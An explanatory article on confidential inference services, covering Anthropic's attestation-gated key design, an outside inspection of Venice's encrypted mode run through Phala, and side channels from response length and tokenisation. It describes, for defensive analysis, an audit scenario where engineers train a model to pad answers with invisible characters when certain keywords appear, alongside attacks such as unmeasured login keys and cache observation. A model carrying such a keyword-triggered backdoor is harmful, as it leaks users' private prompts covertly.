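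## Confidential inference services: what they promise and what a user can check

Chatbot users have to let the service decide when to attest the GPU, a decision they could make themselves if they rented a B200 directly. Their questions may also pass through several other machines before reaching a GPU. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a design in 2025 for keeping prompts and weights encrypted outside a small trusted program. Venice, an AI service, already sells encrypted inference, and in August 2026 one of its users tested how much of it an outsider could verify.

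### Anthropic's design

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, explains how to build such a service. Pattern Labs is an AI security company now called Irregular. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a shorter post by Anthropic, describes how Anthropic might apply the ideas to Claude.

The white paper describes two separate aims, and a service can pursue either without the other. One is to protect user data by keeping prompts and answers from everyone except the user and the model. The other is to protect the model by keeping its weights and architecture from the company that hosts it.

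Two of Anthropic's servers need the unencrypted text of a prompt. The API server receives the request and turns it into tokens, and the inference server runs the model. In the planned arrangement, the warfarin question would arrive encrypted at the API server, which would decrypt it, process it and encrypt it again. The question would stay encrypted until it reached the loader, a small program in its own virtual machine that passes data to the accelerator (the GPU or similar chip). The loader would encrypt the answer before returning it. The weights need to be decrypted only at the loader.

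Most of the inference server's code could therefore change often without anyone having to trust it. But the post doesn't cover the security of the API server, which also handles every prompt in plain text, so a user couldn't conclude from this design alone that Anthropic's staff are unable to read prompts.

Anthropic called the post "just a sketch" and said it was too early to forecast features. In October 2026, LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026) reported that Anthropic would take on the technology and staff of Opaque, a confidential computing firm, to secure the work of AI agents. This shows continued interest in the technology, but it doesn't establish that Claude's users can verify anything yet.

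### Releasing keys only after attestation

The host stores the weights $W$ in encrypted form and never receives the key. In the white paper's scheme, a data key $k$ encrypts the weights, and a master key $m$, held by a separate key service, encrypts the data key. The host can safely store both results:

$$E_k(W) \quad \text{and} \quad E_m(k)$$

When the loader starts, it gets $k$ in four steps:

1. It creates a temporary key pair and obtains an attestation report that includes the public key, $p$.
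2. It sends the report and $E_m(k)$ to the key service over an encrypted connection.
3. The service checks the report, recovers $k$ and returns $E_p(k)$.
4. The loader decrypts $k$ with its temporary private key, then uses $k$ to decrypt the weights.

The host carries all these messages but can't read $k$. Users can protect their prompts in a similar way by checking the report themselves and encrypting each prompt to the public key in it.

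The scheme depends on who controls the key service. A cloud company's service is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account could give themselves access to the weights by editing one policy. A service on the model owner's premises avoids this but requires the owner to write secure code for checking attestation, which is easy to get wrong. The third option is to run the key service inside the protected environment, so the master key never leaves it. According to the white paper, a RAND report on protecting model weights effectively requires this for models whose theft would be most dangerous.

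The key service also has to stop releasing keys to old versions of the loader with known flaws, since their attestation would still be accurate. It can release a secret to the wrong program if the attestation covers too little. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* gives an example from the company's C8s system, where several containers share a confidential VM. The launch measurements cover the VM but not containers that start later, so two different containers present the same attestation. If the key service checked only those measurements, either container could fetch the other's secrets. The company therefore had to add a separate proof of which container was requesting a secret.

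### Accelerators with and without built-in protection

The white paper describes two arrangements for accelerators with their own protection. In the first, only the accelerator can obtain the decryption key, and the CPU passes along ciphertext that it can't read. In the second, a protected environment on the CPU decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the accelerator. The H100 works in the second way, so attacks on the CPU, such as Mior, endanger prompts even when the GPU is sound.

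In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 reports learning at an October 2025 workshop that Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, did not yet support confidential computing. By the following month, Anthropic had partnerships with Google Cloud, Amazon and Microsoft, so a design that required NVIDIA's confidential mode would probably have excluded some of Anthropic's hardware.

For these chips, the white paper suggests attaching the accelerator to the CPU's protected environment. The CPU or the hypervisor could block all other software from reaching the accelerator, or the operator could treat the entire VM as protected and assign the accelerator to that VM. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is "not airtight", because the data travels from the CPU to the accelerator unencrypted.

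Anthropic's loader takes this approach. It presents itself to the rest of the inference server as a "virtual accelerator", and the hypervisor isolates its VM. According to the post, methods for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator were not yet well established, so Anthropic would rely on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the building. The H100's confidential mode, by contrast, assumes that the hypervisor can't be trusted. Anthropic's design could limit the damage from an intruder in its own inference software, but it wouldn't protect prompts from a hostile cloud operator.

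### Risks in the white paper

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the risks into systemic risks, which come from the components a service relies on, and introduced risks, which come from how its developers build and run it.

| Source of the risk | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Components (systemic) | Flaws in the CPU's isolation, the hypervisor or the accelerator; tampering at a supplier; broken or misused cryptography; theft of attestation keys |
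| Inference service (introduced) | An unchecked or debuggable environment; bugs in the trusted program; intercepted traffic; overly broad access rules; accelerator protections left off |
| Weights and keys (introduced) | Loose rules on decryption; old software that can still get keys; a key service under the wrong party's control; excessive reuse of keys; theft of encrypted weights for later decryption |
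| Development and build (introduced) | Compromised workstations or build machines; one party building the software without a way for the others to check it |

WhatsApp's failure to check its GPUs was an introduced risk, and Meta could fix it by changing its own software. Mior was a systemic risk, so customers had to wait for fixes from AMD and their server makers. The white paper leaves the links between accelerators out of scope and doesn't mention resets.

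### The path of a Venice prompt

Venice offers two protected modes, described in its technical guide, *TEE E2EE Models*. In TEE (trusted execution environment) mode, the model runs on protected hardware, but Venice still receives the request as plain text. In E2EE (end-to-end encryption) mode, the user's device encrypts the prompt using a key from an attestation report, and Venice should handle only ciphertext. A user who wants to hide a question about warfarin from Venice therefore needs E2EE mode.

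Other companies run the protected machines for Venice. NEAR AI (2026), which serves some of Venice's models, promised that nobody, "including the infrastructure provider", could see the data. Phala, which serves others, promised that neither its node operators nor Venice could see prompts or outputs.

Juraj Bednar, who develops a program that connects ordinary AI tools to Venice's encrypted mode, spent several days testing what the evidence covered. He listed the gaps in a social media post of 6 August (Juraj, 2026), and his longer account, *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, describes the path a prompt takes. The user's device encrypts the prompt for a gateway that Phala operates in a TDX VM. The gateway decrypts the prompt and forwards it to a router, which sends it to a GPU node where the model runs.

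| Hop | What Bednar could verify | What stayed uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Device to gateway | Intel's signature, the gateway's key and the version of its source code | The compiled program, and whether anyone could log in |
| Gateway to router | The router's evidence, against Intel's certificates | Whether that evidence was current |
| Router to GPU node | Nothing about the software that serves the model | Whether that software records prompts |

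The gateway's program, not the device, checks the router before forwarding the prompt, and ties its connection to the key in the router's evidence. A user who trusts that program can therefore trust its check. The gateway also signs a receipt with a hash of the router's evidence, which Bednar downloaded and confirmed. But the gateway doesn't publish the random number it sent to the router, so an outsider can't rule out that old evidence was reused.

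The gateway also sent the prompt when the next machine failed verification. It had a setting to block data in that case, but the setting was off on the route Venice used. When Bednar tried to turn it on from the client, Venice's API rejected the request. The gateway recorded the failure in the receipt, so even a careful user could learn of it only after the prompt had been sent.

### Code compiled at boot and a possible way in

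The gateway compiled its program each time it started, so its attestation identified the source code but not the compiled program. *Verifying TEE Applications*, a guide to Phala's dstack toolkit, presents compiling inside the protected environment as a way to guarantee build integrity. In principle, this can replace a reproducible build, because if the measured environment always compiles the source code in the same way, a user who has read that code knows what will run.

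The gateway's build, however, also used a cache $c$ that persisted between starts and that nobody measured. The program was therefore

$$B = \text{build}(s, c)$$

and the evidence fixed only $s$. Someone who could alter the cache might change $B$ without changing the attestation. Bednar doesn't report finding an altered cache.

Remote login was the more direct danger. The gateway's start-up script could install a key that let its holder log in with full privileges over SSH, a standard remote-access protocol, and read every prompt that passed through the gateway. Whoever deployed the gateway could supply this key as an encrypted setting, and the attestation didn't show whether they had. As with the environment variables on WhatsApp's servers, the measured code accepted an unmeasured input that could defeat the protection.

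The gateway also ran a development version of dstack's operating system, with remote login and a serial console enabled. Phala had not published this image, so Bednar couldn't rebuild it. Switching to a production image should remove the login access, but production images need checking too. The 2025 zkSecurity audit *Phala dstack* found that the production image included QEMU's guest agent, a program that lets the host send commands to software inside a VM.

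Bednar concludes that Venice could not read prompts in the encrypted mode, but that Phala could if it had installed a login key or if the software on the GPU node kept logs. The claim about Venice is slightly too strong, because the gateway's settings also allowed public logs and detailed error messages, which could expose fragments of failed requests. Bednar found no evidence that anyone had read a prompt, but users had to trust Phala for part of what it promised.

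Neither Venice nor Phala appears to have replied publicly to the inspection or announced fixes, and Venice's guide doesn't mention the inspection. Part of the problem had been public since May, when Andrew Miller's dashboard *Is private inference real yet?*, which tests providers' evidence every day, reported that models Phala served through another company, RedPill, ran on development images with the same kind of login script.

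The dashboard also shows that the evidence a user can get depends heavily on the chosen model. In a May test of four encrypted Venice models, only the one that NEAR AI served returned evidence. It passed the checks on its TDX quote, key and GPU, but the machine behind the gateway failed verification. Requests to two other models timed out, and the fourth had no attestation available.

Venice's guide sensibly advises users to check the TDX quote on their own device, but they need reliable software to do it. According to the dashboard, Phala's verifier read the signed results from Intel's and NVIDIA's checking services without verifying the signatures, so it could have accepted a forged result.

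### Resets, missing attestation and unmeasured software

The table applies the hazards from earlier cases to both services. The entries on resets are inferred, since neither Anthropic nor Bednar discusses them.

| | Anthropic's design | Venice in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The host resets the accelerator | The loader may send the weights and new prompts to a device nobody has checked again | Unmeasured software on the GPU node decides whether to attest again |
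| Nobody attests the accelerator | Protection depends on the compute provider | The prompt may still go through after a failed check |
| Unmeasured software drives the accelerator | The loader rejects programs without Anthropic's signature | The software could record prompts |

After a reset, Anthropic's loader would have to reload the weights, which it could do without contacting the key service if it had kept the data key. A safer loader would discard the key after each load, so every reload would require new attestation. But if the accelerator can't attest itself, the new evidence would describe only the loader. A substitute device would receive the prompt and the weights unencrypted, so it would not need to imitate a GPU's encrypted session.

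On Venice's route, a GPU reset might not interrupt the connection between the router and the GPU node, because the node's VM would keep running. There might then be no trigger for the router to check the node again. The receipt would still describe the state before the reset.

Anthropic addresses unmeasured software by requiring programs to be signed. The untrusted part of its inference server chooses what the accelerator runs, but the loader accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed and the company's build system has signed. This stops an intruder from running a program that copies prompts. However, users can't learn from this check which program ran, and the post doesn't explain how the loader would reject an old signed program with a known flaw.

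Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere, another AI company, plans to publish all of its serving software so that auditors can confirm the software doesn't log or export data. Customers would still need measurements to confirm that Cohere was running the published version.

The weights on Venice's GPU nodes were also unmeasured. Bednar treats this as a question of correctness, because a substitute model gives worse answers but doesn't leak the prompt, though a model can also leak information through the length of its answers. On 5 May, a client described on Miller's dashboard detected NEAR AI's service answering a request for a DeepSeek model with a Qwen model. To address such substitution, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) proposes that the provider commit to a model in advance and supply a cryptographic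 proof that this model produced each answer.

### What the length of an answer reveals

Encryption hides what an answer contains but not how long it is. In finding TOB-WAPI-16 of the WhatsApp audit, Hess and colleagues describe a scenario in which Meta engineers train a model to add many invisible characters to its answer whenever a prompt contains certain keywords. The user sees an ordinary summary, but the engineers can pick out the unusually long answers in the encrypted traffic leaving the VM. They then use some other flaw to target the users who received those answers.

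Attestation wouldn't reveal this attack, because the VM would be running approved software and a model whose hash was in the public log. Only reviewers under contract to Meta may examine the model, and they might not find the trigger. The auditors rated the severity low and the difficulty high. Meta agreed that the attack would leak "minimal information about unidentified users" and left the finding unresolved.

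The auditors' short-term advice was to pad answers with a scheme such as Padmé, which rounds lengths up so that similar messages look the same. For a message of $L$ bytes, it computes

$$e = \lfloor \log_2 L \rfloor, \qquad s = \lfloor \log_2 e \rfloor + 1$$

and rounds $L$ up to a multiple of $2^{e-s}$. A summary of 1,000 bytes becomes 1,024, and so does one of 1,010. But a summary of 5,000 bytes becomes 5,120, so the engineers could still recognise a fivefold difference. Padmé therefore helps against accidental leaks more than against the attack in the finding. The auditors' longer-term suggestion, a strict maximum length, would limit the signal, and padding every answer to that maximum would remove it.

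Venice's encrypted mode probably reveals lengths in finer detail. Its guide recommends streaming, in which the answer arrives in separately encrypted pieces, and gives 186 hexadecimal characters as the minimum length of an encrypted message. That equals 93 bytes, exactly enough for a 65-byte public key, a 12-byte initialisation vector and a 16-byte tag. AES-GCM adds no padding, so a piece with $n$ bytes of text should take up

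$$186 + 2n$$

characters. The word "warfarin" alone would take up 202. If answers use this format, Venice can calculate the length of every piece it relays, though many words have the same length.

Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) lists earlier research on leaks through response length and timing. The number of tokens in an answer can reveal the target language of a translation or the category a model has assigned to a text. Timing can reveal more when a service speeds up predictable passages by guessing several tokens ahead. Some services also reuse stored work from earlier prompts, so an unusually fast response can show that someone else recently sent similar text.

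### What the tokeniser reveals

A host may also learn something about a prompt before it reaches the GPU. WhatsApp's servers split messages into tokens on the CPU with tiktoken, an open-source program that looks up each text fragment in a table. For a fragment $f$ and a table with $n$ slots, the position is roughly

$$i = h(f) \bmod n$$

where $h$ is a hash function. In finding TOB-WAPI-26, Hess and colleagues point out that tiktoken's hash function has no secret key, so an attacker can calculate every fragment's position in advance.

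The host can't read the table in the VM's encrypted memory, but it may be able to tell which parts the VM uses by watching the processor's caches, which are small, fast memories that hold recently used data. If "warfarin" is always in slot 5,812 and the VM reads that slot, the host has a strong clue about the message. Published tools can make these observations precise by advancing an SEV-SNP VM one instruction at a time, though this may slow the VM noticeably. An attacker's program on the same processor core might be able to watch the caches without slowing the VM.

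The auditors didn't attempt the attack and rated the finding informational. Meta left it unresolved and said it would follow the research. It did adopt the auditors' first recommendation, which was to switch off simultaneous multithreading, which lets two programs share a core. Meta could still adopt a stronger remedy, either by giving the table a new secret key for each message, so that positions calculated in advance would be useless, or by splitting the text into tokens on the user's phone.
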